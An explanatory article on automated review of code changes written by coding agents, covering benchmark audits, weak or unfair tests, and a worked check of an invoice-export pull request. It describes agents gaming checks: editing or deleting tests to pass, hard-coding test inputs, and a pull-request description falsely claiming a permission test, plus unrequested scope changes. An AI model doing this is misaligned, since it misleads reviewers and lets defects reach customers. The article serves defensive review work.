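# Automated review of AI-assisted code changes: what it must verify

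## What is an automated review stage, and why do teams add one?

An automated review stage is a step in software development in which a program examines a proposed code change before it enters the shared codebase. The program may comment on the change, block it or approve it. Today the reviewer is usually a language model with tools. It reads the changed lines, searches the rest of the code, sometimes runs commands, and then reports findings, each describing one problem. Programmers have reviewed one another's code for half a century, and simpler programs have long helped them. But more and more code now comes from coding agents, which write faster than people can read. A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (a project's files and their history), edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task.

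### One change, from request to deployment

Suppose an online shop wants its customers to be able to download their invoices, and somebody writes a ticket for the change. The ticket contains the stated intent, which is what the requester said the code should do. A well-written ticket also breaks that intent into acceptance criteria, which are single conditions that someone can check. Here, the criteria are that a signed-in customer sees a download button beside each order, that the file is a PDF, and that nobody can fetch another customer's invoice. At this point only the requester can stop a bad idea, by dropping it or making it more precise.

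A coding agent works on the ticket in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, network addresses and credentials a program can reach. The sandbox can stop a forbidden action, such as a connection to an unknown server, but it doesn't check whether the code is correct.

When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request, which submits the proposed change and a description for review before anyone merges the change into the shared codebase. The core of a pull request is the diff, the lines that the change adds and removes. Opening a pull request doesn't block anything, but it determines what all later reviewers will examine.

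A server then builds the software and runs the project's tests. This step stops a change that does not compile or that fails a test, but it does not check behaviour that no test covers. Static analysis runs afterwards or at the same time. It examines the code without running it and checks it against fixed rules, so it catches only the patterns those rules describe. The simplest tools, called linters, catch style errors and common mistakes. More complex tools trace how data moves through a program and can flag, for instance, a customer's input that reaches a database query unfiltered.

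Now suppose that the agent's code looks up an invoice by the number in the web address without checking whose invoice it is. The tests pass because the agent wrote them for a customer downloading her own invoice, and the static analyser has no rule about which customer owns which invoice. The agent has also changed the date format on the order page, which nobody requested. An automated reviewer that receives the ticket along with the diff and the surrounding code can report both problems. Both are failures of conformance, which means that a change does everything its stated intent requires and nothing else. Depending on the team's settings, the reviewer's findings either appear as comments or block the change.

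The human reviewer has the same diff, plus knowledge that no file records, such as a plan to replace the whole invoice system next month, and can ask for corrections or reject the change. The next step is the merge gate, the rule that sets which checks and approvals a change needs before it can be merged. The gate checks only statuses (tests green, one approval, no open blocking finding) and blocks any change that lacks one. Deployment then releases the merged code to customers. The team watches error rates and can roll the release back if something crashes, but an invoice leak wouldn't cause a crash. If the leak got this far, it would be an escaped defect, which is a defect that passes every check and reaches the merged code.

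Teams usually run quick checks first so that people do not spend time reading code that fails to compile. The order varies, and some teams run the automated reviewer before a pull request exists.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer does. Precision is the share of its findings that are correct. Recall is the share of the real defects that it finds. If a change contains 10 real defects, and the reviewer reports 8 findings of which 6 are correct and point to 6 different defects, then:

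- precision = 6 / 8 = 75%
- recall = 6 / 10 = 60%

The 2 wrong findings are false alarms, reports of a problem where there is none. The 4 defects that the review missed move on to the next step.

Precision and recall are each easy to raise at the expense of the other. On a change with 10 defects, a reviewer that reported only its highest-confidence finding, and was right, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. A reviewer that flagged every line would miss no defects, but its output would be useless. False alarms take up the author's time and eventually make the author stop reading findings, while missed defects affect customers. Precision is easier to measure because a team can estimate it by judging a sample of findings. Measuring recall requires knowing every defect in a change, which nobody does on a live project, so teams have to use changes whose defects somebody planted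 or catalogued beforehand.

### From inspection meetings to language models

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces code review to the formal inspection that Fagan introduced in 1976, a moderated meeting with assigned roles, checklists and a follow-up on every repair. Fagan reported that inspections caught up to 80% of errors before testing began. The meetings were slow, and Votta later found that reviewers spotted most defects while preparing alone. Open-source projects such as the Linux kernel discussed patches by email instead. GitHub, a code-hosting site launched in 2008, made the pull request the common form of review. To help reviewers, teams automated builds and tests, then added linters and other bots that posted their results on the pull request. During the 2010s, many companies began requiring these checks to pass before a change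 could be merged. People still judged design, clarity, naming and whether the change met its requirement. Language-model reviewers now comment on these too.

### Why the stage is spreading

The most careful evidence that coding agents strain review comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by two Harvard researchers (Chen and Stratton, 2026). It analyses 300 million work events from 718 firms: GitHub activity, tickets in the task tracker Jira, and calendar entries. Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics, supplied the data and checked the manuscript only for proprietary information.

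The firms adopted AI tools at different times, which lets Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design. They take the change in an outcome at a firm from before to after adoption, and subtract the change over the same months at firms that have not adopted yet. This removes lasting differences between firms and trends that all of them share. They treat the remainder as the effect of the tool, assuming that without it, outcomes at the adopting firms would have changed by the same amount as at the others. A firm that brought in agents just as it started a difficult rewrite would violate that assumption.

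After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but there was no statistically significant rise in completed software, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers left 35% more comments per pull request, and the share of employees who do reviews grew by 14%. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) adds that the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for corrections almost doubled.

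The 49% increase is in total time from submission to merge, including waiting, so it doesn't show that people spend 49% longer reading. Comments and requests for corrections also increased, which a longer queue alone would not explain, so some of the delay probably reflects code that needed more work. The comparison is limited because 95% of the firms had adopted agents by March 2026, when the data ends, leaving few firms to compare with the latest adopters.

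According to Infobae, 80% of these firms already used some form of AI review in March 2026, but AI agents wrote only 23% of the review comments. AI review was evidently not enough to clear the queue, though these figures don't measure how long the queue would have been without it.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of GitHub developers, also attributes the gap between code written and software released to human bottlenecks later in the chain. For agents that work alongside a developer in real time, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At zero, the scarcer of the two would alone set the output, so extra code without extra human work would not increase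 releases. At high values, more of one would make up for less of the other. The estimate is close to zero, which is why reducing the work in the human steps looks so attractive.

In public open-source projects, however, agent pull requests merge faster than human ones in every month that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) covers, and they get less review, although coverage is improving. They probably merge faster because, in many of these projects, the developer who prompts the agent also merges the result and doesn't have to wait for a colleague. Raida and Hou of Rochester Institute of Technology studied 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 and found that a single developer had reviewed, corrected and merged the agent's work in 78.9% of cases, as reported in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). The extra volume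 causes delays in companies, where somebody else must approve each change, and seems to lead to thinner review in small public projects, so an automated reviewer appeals to both for different reasons.

Large pull requests make review delays worse. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), pull requests from Anthropic's agent Claude Code waited longer for a first review, but they were also about eight times the median size of the other groups, so the delay may have more to do with size than with authorship. Management also adds pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized company that committed in mid-2025 to doubling merged pull requests per engineer.

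Vendors report more dramatic figures. LinearB, which sells tools for measuring software teams, examined 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations and found that agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. ETN says one cause is that a change an agent produces on its own may have no clear owner to chase a reviewer. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani cites a vendor's finding that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without review, but cautions that the companies behind such numbers sell products in this market.

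The same caution applies to a survey released in November 2026 by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, because its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells automated review. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* (Kerner, 2026) reports the results. Of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 completed the questionnaire. Forty-five percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Review cycles had slowed since the arrival of AI tools according to 38%, while 25% said they had sped up. These are opinions, but their direction agrees with what Chen and Stratton measured.

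In the same survey, 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. This takes little money or time to set up, but an agent that misread the ticket when writing the code may misread it the same way when reviewing. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst whom Kerner interviewed, would not let the agent that wrote the code be its final validator. In the survey, 82% said that developers still read most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging, though 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail. Only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects, so most of these teams would have trouble telling whether a new review stage had helped.

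### Advising, informing, deciding

An automated reviewer can advise the author, inform a human reviewer, or decide whether to accept the change. In the advisory role, it sends its findings to the author, whether a person or a coding agent, before a colleague reviews the change. The author may ignore them. A false alarm in this role wastes a few minutes, or leads to a needless edit if a coding agent acts on every finding without question. A human reviewer may still catch defects that the automated reviewer misses.

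An automated stage that informs a human reviewer summarises the change and points to the places that deserve attention, while the human keeps the approval. The danger is that it can draw attention to the wrong places. Kamalı and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with AI help raised more low-severity issues but no additional high-severity ones. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said that a human always or usually verifies what the AI tool flags. Verifying flags removes false alarms but does not improve recall. In the example with 10 defects, a person who checks only the 8 findings never sees the 4 defects that the tool missed.

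Deciding means that the reviewer's verdict counts at the merge gate. If the reviewer can block a merge, a false alarm holds up good work until somebody overrides it. If it can approve a change without a person, as CodeRabbit says it allows for most of its own low-risk changes, a missed defect may go straight into the merged code. In the survey, 48% of respondents said that the person who requested a change is accountable for it when one agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, while 14% named the person who approved it.

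## What does a passing test suite leave unchecked?

A test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. Most programs can receive far more inputs than anybody could write tests for, so a test suite only samples the behaviour the software should have. In the invoice example, the sample left out a customer who asks for somebody else's invoice. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a change plausible if it passes a given set of tests, and correct only if it meets the requirement across the program's whole range of use. How strongly a pass supports correctness depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether their expected results are right, and whether the tests ran.

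A task from Django, a Python framework for building websites, shows how small the difference can be. The request was to start the PostgreSQL database client in a new way and hand it the password through an environment variable. Environment variables have to be strings, so Django's own developers converted the password to a string. A coding agent left the conversion out:

```python
# Django's developers
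if passwd:
    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)

# The coding agent
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd

# The test
args, pgpassword = run({'password': 'secret'})
assert pgpassword == 'secret'
```

The agent's patch doesn't convert the password to a string. The test's password is already a string, so the code passes with or without the conversion, but the agent's version fails if a site's settings hold the password as a number. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found 25 agent patches with this omission, all of which had passed. A coverage report, which lists the lines that the tests execute, would not have revealed the omission, because the test does execute the faulty line.

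### What maintainers turn down after the tests pass

The Django task belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects that AI companies have widely used to compare coding agents. The agent receives a description of a problem and the repository from before the fix. It does not see the tests used to grade its patch, and these tests come from the pull request that originally solved the problem. Some of them fail on the old code and must pass after the change, while the others, called regression tests, already pass and must keep passing.

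In an experiment published in March 2026, researchers had four active maintainers from three of these projects judge whether they would merge patches that agents had written for the benchmark. Two maintained scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models and 47 by human developers, without knowing whether an AI or a human had written each one. Of the AI-written pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers either accepted each pull request or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

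The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written pull requests, all of which the projects had originally merged, so a maintainer's verdict is evidently a noisy measure. To allow for this, the researchers divided all acceptance rates by 68%, so that an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The agents' adjusted acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their score from the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. The researchers conclude that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

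The maintainers sorted their reasons by severity. A patch could fail to solve the reported problem, solve it but break other code, or work but fall short on quality, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could in principle have caught the first two kinds of fault, but hardly the third. The mix of faults varied between models. More of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests than its predecessor's, but maintainers also found more that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the change was mostly from patches that failed the tests to patches whose only fault was quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

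The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so these results are old by the field's standards. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again, so the gap doesn't show that agents can't produce a mergeable patch. Other conditions favoured the agents. For example, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally have asked for. The maintainers also had no working test runs or linters to consult, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The researchers saw signs that the gap was growing over time, but the trend can't be distinguished from noise if only the best model of each period is counted.

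### Wrong patches that stronger tests expose

A maintainer may reject a patch because of a bug or a disagreement about style. Yu and colleagues isolated the bugs by writing stronger tests for all 500 tasks and running them on patches that had already passed.

Their system uses a language model, GPT-5, in two stages. In the first, the model reads the problem description, the original fix and the existing tests, and writes additional tests for unusual cases. A program then traces which nearby lines affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model writes tests for any of these that no test has executed yet. In the second stage, the model writes altered versions of the original fix that contain a subtle mistake but still pass the existing tests. A majority vote of three model judgments determines whether each altered version behaves differently from the original. For every wrong version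 that passes the tests, the model writes a test that it fails.

The 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025 had produced 11,041 passing patches. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Two of the researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They found logic errors in 47%, meaning that the patch was based on a wrong idea of what the code should do. Another 35% were incomplete fixes, which handled the main case and missed others. Simpler errors included mismatched types, as with the Django password (7%), and mistakes at the boundaries of a range (6%).

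The model's initial extra tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. The first stage added tests for unexecuted lines, which raised this to 198, and the second added tests aimed at deliberate mistakes, which raised it to 251. Executing more lines added little, which suggests that a team that sets its reviewer a coverage target will miss most of what these tests caught. A review stage can't use this method as is, because the method starts from a fix known to be right, which a reviewer of a new pull request doesn't have.

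A second group found a similar share of wrong patches with a stricter standard of proof. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script then showed that it had changed behaviour shared by the old code and the original fix. By this rule, 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches were wrong. In one of them, the new code ignored an option of the pandas data library that no test used. The rule misses incomplete fixes, which would make the true share higher, but some of its verdicts may be mistaken. When two of the researchers judged 15 of these cases without seeing the verdicts, one agreed with 10 and the other with 12. The patches also came from a small model with 9 billion parameters, so the figure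 is weak evidence about the strongest agents.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or problem description for 59.4% of the tasks.

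In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. One task from pylint, a Python linter, was to make a diagram tool take account of type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem but names the function differently fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that nobody had requested. One task description from the mathematics library SymPy covered a single fault in a function, but the tests came from a pull request that had fixed three. A further 5.1% had other problems. These percentages refer to a selection of hard tasks, where unfair tests are bound to be over-represented. The flawed tasks in the audit make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

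Stricter tests are more likely to reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues checked the tests they had added and found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, these tests enforced details of the original fix that a correct alternative wouldn't need. They corrected the tests before the final count. Even without those 53 tasks, the stronger tests reject 1,683 patches, about 15%, so unfair tests don't explain most of the rejections.

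OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July because a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, led it to estimate that about 30% of those tasks were also broken. Overly strict tests were a main cause, but for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem engineers chose most often was that the tests check too little. The same test suite can therefore be too strict about wording and still not check behaviour closely enough.

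In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (November 2026), Aggarwal and Hu tried to find overly strict tests automatically. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both models answered that some correct fix would fail. On tasks whose status was already known, this method flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public part of SWE-bench Pro. One flagged Django task was only to stop a date field from crashing on very large numbers, but its test requires the field to return the text "0-0-0", which the task description doesn't mention.

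Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by running code. They had a model loosen the disputed requirements and reran 2,186 patches from leading agents that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Part of that is unavoidable, since loosening any test allows more patches to pass. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed too, most of them in five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted requirement had covered. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of rejected patches that were correct. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the judges, so the two steps aren't fully independent.

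Zhang and colleagues counted a test as unfair only when it rejected an actual alternative fix, and they found such tests in 55% of 2,001 training tasks. The maintainers' experiment seems to contradict this. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 tasks, and found a patch worth accepting in only one task. But maintainers also reject working code for poor quality, so their refusals don't show that the tests were fair.

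The audit's remedy for unfair tests is useful outside benchmarks. The auditors usually added the missing requirement to the task description and left the test unchanged, so it stayed just as strict. With eight attempts at each task, a model succeeded 2.1 more times per task on average after the repairs, while its average on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one case, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven. The remedy doesn't work for every unfair test, since only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the audit's checks.

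These rates should not be applied to everyday projects, where the agent can usually read the existing tests and use the names they require. In those projects too, a failing test shows only that the code and the test conflict. Before anyone changes either, a reviewer has to find out whether the request or the existing code specifies the detail on which they differ.

### What to ask of the tests in a pull request

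In the benchmarks, the agent cannot access the tests. In a real project, it often writes new tests together with the code and can edit the old ones. Wu and colleagues warn that if the agent misreads the ticket, its tests can contain the same error as its code. An automated reviewer should therefore examine those tests as closely as the code.

It can begin by running each new test twice, on the code before the change and on the code after it. The four possible results mean different things:

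| Old code | New code | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | The test detects something that the change introduced |
| passes | passes | The test protects existing behaviour, or checks nothing useful |
| fails | fails | The fix is incomplete, or the test itself is wrong |
| passes | fails | The change broke or replaced existing behaviour |

A test for a bug fix should fail on the old code. The reviewer must also check why it failed, because a test that calls a newly added function will crash on the old code no matter what it checks. Some good changes have no ordinary test that would fail on the old code. A performance fix, for instance, doesn't change the results, so its tests pass on both versions and don't show whether the code got faster.

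The reviewer also needs to check whether the agent removed or weakened any tests. The diff of the test files shows deleted tests, changed expected values and new skip instructions. Running the test files from before the change against the new code is more reliable. Each failure shows an expectation that the new code no longer meets. If the ticket called for the new behaviour, the old test was out of date and the agent was right to edit it. If not, the agent may have changed the test to fit its own mistake.

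This kind of tampering seems to be rare in public code. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), a comparison of agent-supported and human pull requests, looked for failing tests made to pass by editing expected values or deleting them. It found this in 0.79% of the test methods modified by agent-supported pull requests, compared with 0.49% for human ones. The cases were strongly concentrated. A reviewer that treats every edited test as suspect would raise many false alarms, but the check is still worth running because it takes little effort and missed tampering can do a lot of damage.

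The production code may also contain a special case for the tested input. In crude form it looks like this:

```python
def invoice_total(order):
    if order.id == 1042:        # the order used in the test
        return Decimal("59.90")
    return sum(item.price for item in order.items)
```

The last line ignores quantities, and the special case lets the only test pass despite the error. A reviewer can search the diff for values that also occur in the tests, although a constant may legitimately appear in both. Running the code on a few other orders gives stronger evidence. A team can also keep some tests where the agent can't read them or see their results until it has finished, so that it can't fit its code to them. Wu and colleagues recommend this separation for a final assessment.

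Weak tests are a bigger problem than dishonest ones. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files from five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained only weak signs of a check on the result, or no explicit sign at all. A test without such a check passes as long as the code doesn't crash. *Testing with Coding Agents* found that agents' tests include a check on the result more often than human tests do. Both findings can be true because Banik counts every change to a test file, which can include edits not meant to add a check. Either finding gives reviewers a reason to read what a test asserts and to give no credit for the mere presence of a test file.

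Some tests replace a real component, such as a payment service, with a mock that returns a prepared answer. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a test that mocks the database can't reveal a faulty query. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. If a mock replaces the component that the change affects, the reviewer should ask for a test that uses the real one.

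Finally, the reviewer needs evidence that the tests ran, beyond the agent's own report that they all passed. Wu and colleagues describe an older program-repair experiment on the PHP language in which the patched interpreter was used to help determine whether its own tests passed. They recommend keeping a list of the tests and the outcome of each, so that a skipped test or a crash in the test runner can't be mistaken for a success.

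### Writing new tests from the diff

Many pull requests include no tests. *ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) cites a study of 160 popular GitHub projects in which, on average, 63% of the merged pull requests that changed production code touched no test file. The ADAPT system writes the missing tests from the diff.

An agent reads the changed lines and the surrounding code, then drafts tests in new files. It is not allowed to change existing tests. A separate tool runs each draft on the new code and on the old code. If no test passes on the new code, the tool reports that the expected results are probably wrong. If the tests pass on both versions, they are too general to detect the change, and the agent has to make them more specific. Once at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new, the tool lists the changed lines that such tests have not yet executed, and the agent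 works on covering those lines.

Haratian and colleagues tested ADAPT on 426 pull requests from SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, it produced at least one test that distinguished the old code from the new for 62.0% of the pull requests. An earlier system, BLAST, reached 35.4% with the same model. With GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model, ADAPT reached 89.9%, at a cost of about four cents per pull request. The double run filtered out 85% of all the tests that the two models submitted.

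Four people rated a sample of 70 successful ADAPT tests from each model. GPT-5 mini's tests averaged 4.54 out of 5 for checking something that matters and 4.35 for precision. In 64% of the ratings, the generated tests covered behaviour that the developers' tests had missed. In 78%, the developers' tests covered something that the generated tests had missed. ADAPT's tests are therefore better as an addition to a developer's tests than as a replacement.

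ADAPT's main limitation is that it takes the new code as the definition of correct behaviour and never reads the problem description. If the new code contains a mistake, the agent may write a test that expects the mistake, and that test will fail when somebody fixes the code. The evaluation could not show how often this happens, because all 426 changes were fixes that the projects had accepted. The 89.9% therefore measures how well ADAPT detects changes in behaviour. Haratian and colleagues note that it does not measure whether the change was right or how many bugs the tests would find.

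In a review, such tests are most useful for showing differences. The reviewer runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and collects every case where the results differ. Wu and colleagues treat such a difference as a reason to look closer, since both versions can be acceptable. On the invoice change, comparing the order page would immediately reveal the new date format, but the reviewer would have to go back to the ticket to decide whether anybody wanted it.

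## How can a reviewer check that a change does what was asked and nothing more?

A reviewer can start with the ticket, but it rarely contains the whole request. People add conditions in the ticket's comments, in a specification or in a chat with the coding agent, and the agent then writes its own account of the change. A reviewer that gets only the diff has little to compare it with. In an experiment described in *Automated code review*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both older models, judged code less accurately without the problem description.

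### Where people record what they want

Suppose the online shop's next ticket reads "Let users export their own invoices as CSV" (a plain-text table format that spreadsheets can open). The ticket is the most trustworthy record of the request because the requester wrote it before any code existed. But the reviewer may not have it. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which 34.3% of pull requests had no link to an issue, GitHub's term for a ticket. A link can also be wrong. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) describes a pull request in DVC, a data-versioning tool, that fixed one issue and linked to an unrelated one.

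Comments on an issue can change the request. Wang and colleagues found that later comments had supplied missing details or redefined the problem in 18 of the 500 tasks (3.6%) in SWE-bench Verified, even though people had already screened those tasks for clarity. In SWE-Gym, which had no such screening, the share was 14%. A reviewer that reads only the opening post may therefore check the change against an outdated request. Anyone can comment on a public project, so the reviewer also needs to know who wrote each comment. Wang and colleagues counted a request as incomplete or changed only if a maintainer had asked for the missing detail or agreed to the revision, and a reviewer could follow the same rule.

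A specification sets rules for many tickets, for instance that customers may see only their own billing data. It can fill the gaps in a short ticket if somebody keeps it up to date. If a ticket contradicts the specification, the reviewer has to ask whether the requester wanted an exception or forgot the rule.

When somebody works with a coding agent, part of the request exists only in the prompt history. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) cites an analysis of about 6,000 coding sessions in which users pushed back against the agent's output in 44% of turns. Each correction may contain a requirement recorded nowhere else. But the history also contains abandoned ideas, outdated conclusions, copied documents, and sometimes passwords or instructions from untrusted sources. The user's messages, especially the later ones, are good evidence of intent, but the agent's messages show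 only how it understood them.

The pull request description is the least trustworthy record of the request, because the author, often the agent, writes it after the code. The reviewer can still use it as a list of claims to test.

### When one agent writes both the code and the description

Suppose the agent takes "their own invoices" to mean "invoices, for anyone who is signed in". It writes code to do this and describes the change as "Signed-in users can export invoices as CSV". A reviewer that takes its acceptance criteria from this description will find that the change meets them all, but this shows only that the agent's code and description are consistent. The same problem arises if the agent wrote the criteria, even before writing the code, because it had already misread the request.

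In the workflow that Kamalı and colleagues propose, one agent writes the title and description from the diff, and another looks for the matching issue and writes a new one if it finds none. A later agent compares the change with the issue, but if the issue was generated to fit the pull request, that comparison can hardly fail. As a safeguard, the human author must confirm the generated texts before submitting the change. This works if the author remembers the request and reads carefully, but approving a fluent description takes much less thought than writing one.

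Measurements of how well descriptions match changes can also be circular. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared samples of agent and human pull requests. Agents described individual commits (the saved steps that make up a pull request) slightly better than people did, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68, but described whole pull requests slightly worse, at 0.86 against 0.88. The pull request score measures how similar the description is to the commit messages, so a false claim that the agent made in both would raise it.

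To avoid the problem, a reviewer can extract the criteria from the request before it sees the diff or the description, preferably in a separate session with access to neither. A separate session of the same model might still misread the request the same way. For a change that affects money or private data, it's worth having the requester confirm the criteria, which takes a minute if there are three or four.

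### Exact, missing, tangled, or both

A change can leave out something that the requester wanted, and it can add something that nobody wanted. These are separate questions, so there are four possible outcomes. Işık and colleagues defined them for comparing a pull request with its issue, according to Altunhan, Kamalı and Tüzün (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments*:

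| | Nothing unrelated added | Something unrelated added |
|---|---|---|
| **Request fully met** | Exact | Tangling |
| **Part of the request absent** | Missing | Missing and tangling |

Altunhan and colleagues gave a model rules for some borderline cases. If the issue specifies an implementation, the change must follow it closely. Otherwise, any complete solution counts as exact. If a large issue is split across several pull requests, each must fully solve one part. Tidying unrelated code counts as tangling, even if the tidying is good.

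Işık and colleagues labelled 194 closed pull requests from Transformers, a widely used Python library for language models. They found that 68% did exactly what was asked, 16.5% left something out, 13.4% added something unrelated, and 2.1% did both. Of the 163 pull requests the project merged, 75% were exact, compared with 29% of the 31 it closed without merging. The maintainers may have knowingly merged some of the inexact ones, for example because they planned to finish the work later.

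The labels are hard to apply reliably. Altunhan and colleagues had two experienced Python programmers independently label another 206 pull requests. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.575, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best of the six models the researchers trained for the task was right in 66% of test cases, slightly less than if it had always answered "exact". These were small or older models, but because people also disagree this often, a label alone is a poor reason to block a merge. A finding is more useful if it names the criterion and the lines in question, so that the author can check it.

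### The check, step by step

For the CSV ticket, the coding agent submits this change:

```diff
+ @app.get("/invoices/export")
+ @login_required
+ def export_invoices():
+     customer_id = request.args["customer_id"]
+     invoices = Invoice.query.filter_by(customer_id=customer_id)
+     return csv_response(invoices)

- SESSION_TIMEOUT_MINUTES = 30
+ SESSION_TIMEOUT_MINUTES = 240

+ def test_export_returns_csv(client, alice):
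+     client.login(alice)
+     response = client.get(f"/invoices/export?customer_id={alice.id}")
+     assert response.mimetype == "text/csv"
```

The agent's description is "Adds CSV export for invoices. Users can export only their own invoices, and a permission test covers this."

Before opening the diff, the reviewer turns the shop's ticket into three acceptance criteria: a signed-in user can export invoices, the file is valid CSV, and it contains that user's invoices and nobody else's. Each criterion should quote the words it rests on. The last rests on "their own", which is easy to miss. If the reviewer can't point to any words in the ticket, the specification or an authorised comment, it has invented the criterion. The ticket doesn't mention columns, for example, so a reviewer that rejects the change because the file has no tax column is enforcing a requirement that nobody set.

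Next, the reviewer links each criterion to the lines that implement it and to evidence that those lines work. A run that shows the behaviour is stronger evidence than code that looks right.

| Criterion | Lines in the diff | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed-in user can export invoices | The new route and its login check | The new test signs in and receives a response | Met |
| The file is valid CSV | `csv_response(invoices)` | The test checks only the declared file type, so the reviewer exports a file and opens it | Met |
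| The file contains only the user's own invoices | `filter_by(customer_id=customer_id)` | Signed in as Bob, the reviewer requests Alice's customer number and receives her invoices | Not met |

The filter in the last row uses the customer number from the web address, which anyone can change, so it doesn't check ownership even though it appears to. The login check confirms only that somebody is signed in. Before reporting the ownership check as missing, the reviewer has to look beyond the diff, because existing code might already refuse requests for other customers' data. Signing in as Bob and requesting another customer's data shows whether it does. If the request succeeds, the author has a failure to reproduce.

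The reviewer then goes through the changed lines and asks which criterion each one serves. Some lines, such as an import or a test, serve one indirectly. When in doubt, the reviewer can revert a line and see whether any criterion fails. The export works just as well with the session timeout back at 30 minutes, so the ticket doesn't require that change. The agent may have had a reason for it, perhaps a large export that outlasted a session, but a four-hour timeout affects every customer, including those on shared computers. The reviewer should report the line and suggest removing it or submitting it separately. Kamalı and colleagues point out that unrelated edits make important ones easier to miss, and that one disputed part can delay a change that is otherwise ready.

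This step works only if the reviewer sees the entire diff. The five open models that Altunhan and colleagues trained could read at most 8,192 tokens (word fragments). The diff came last in the input, and the software cut off whatever didn't fit. A reviewer with such a limit might never see the new timeout, so it can't conclude that the change contains nothing extra. On a large pull request, it should list the changed sections and tick off each one.

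The reviewer also splits the description into separate claims and looks in the diff for the code behind each one. One claim is that a test covers permissions. Such a test would sign in as one customer, request another's invoices and expect a refusal. The only new test has Alice requesting her own invoices, so the claim is false, and a busy colleague who believes it may not check permissions. The reviewer then checks the diff for significant changes that the description leaves out, and finds the timeout.

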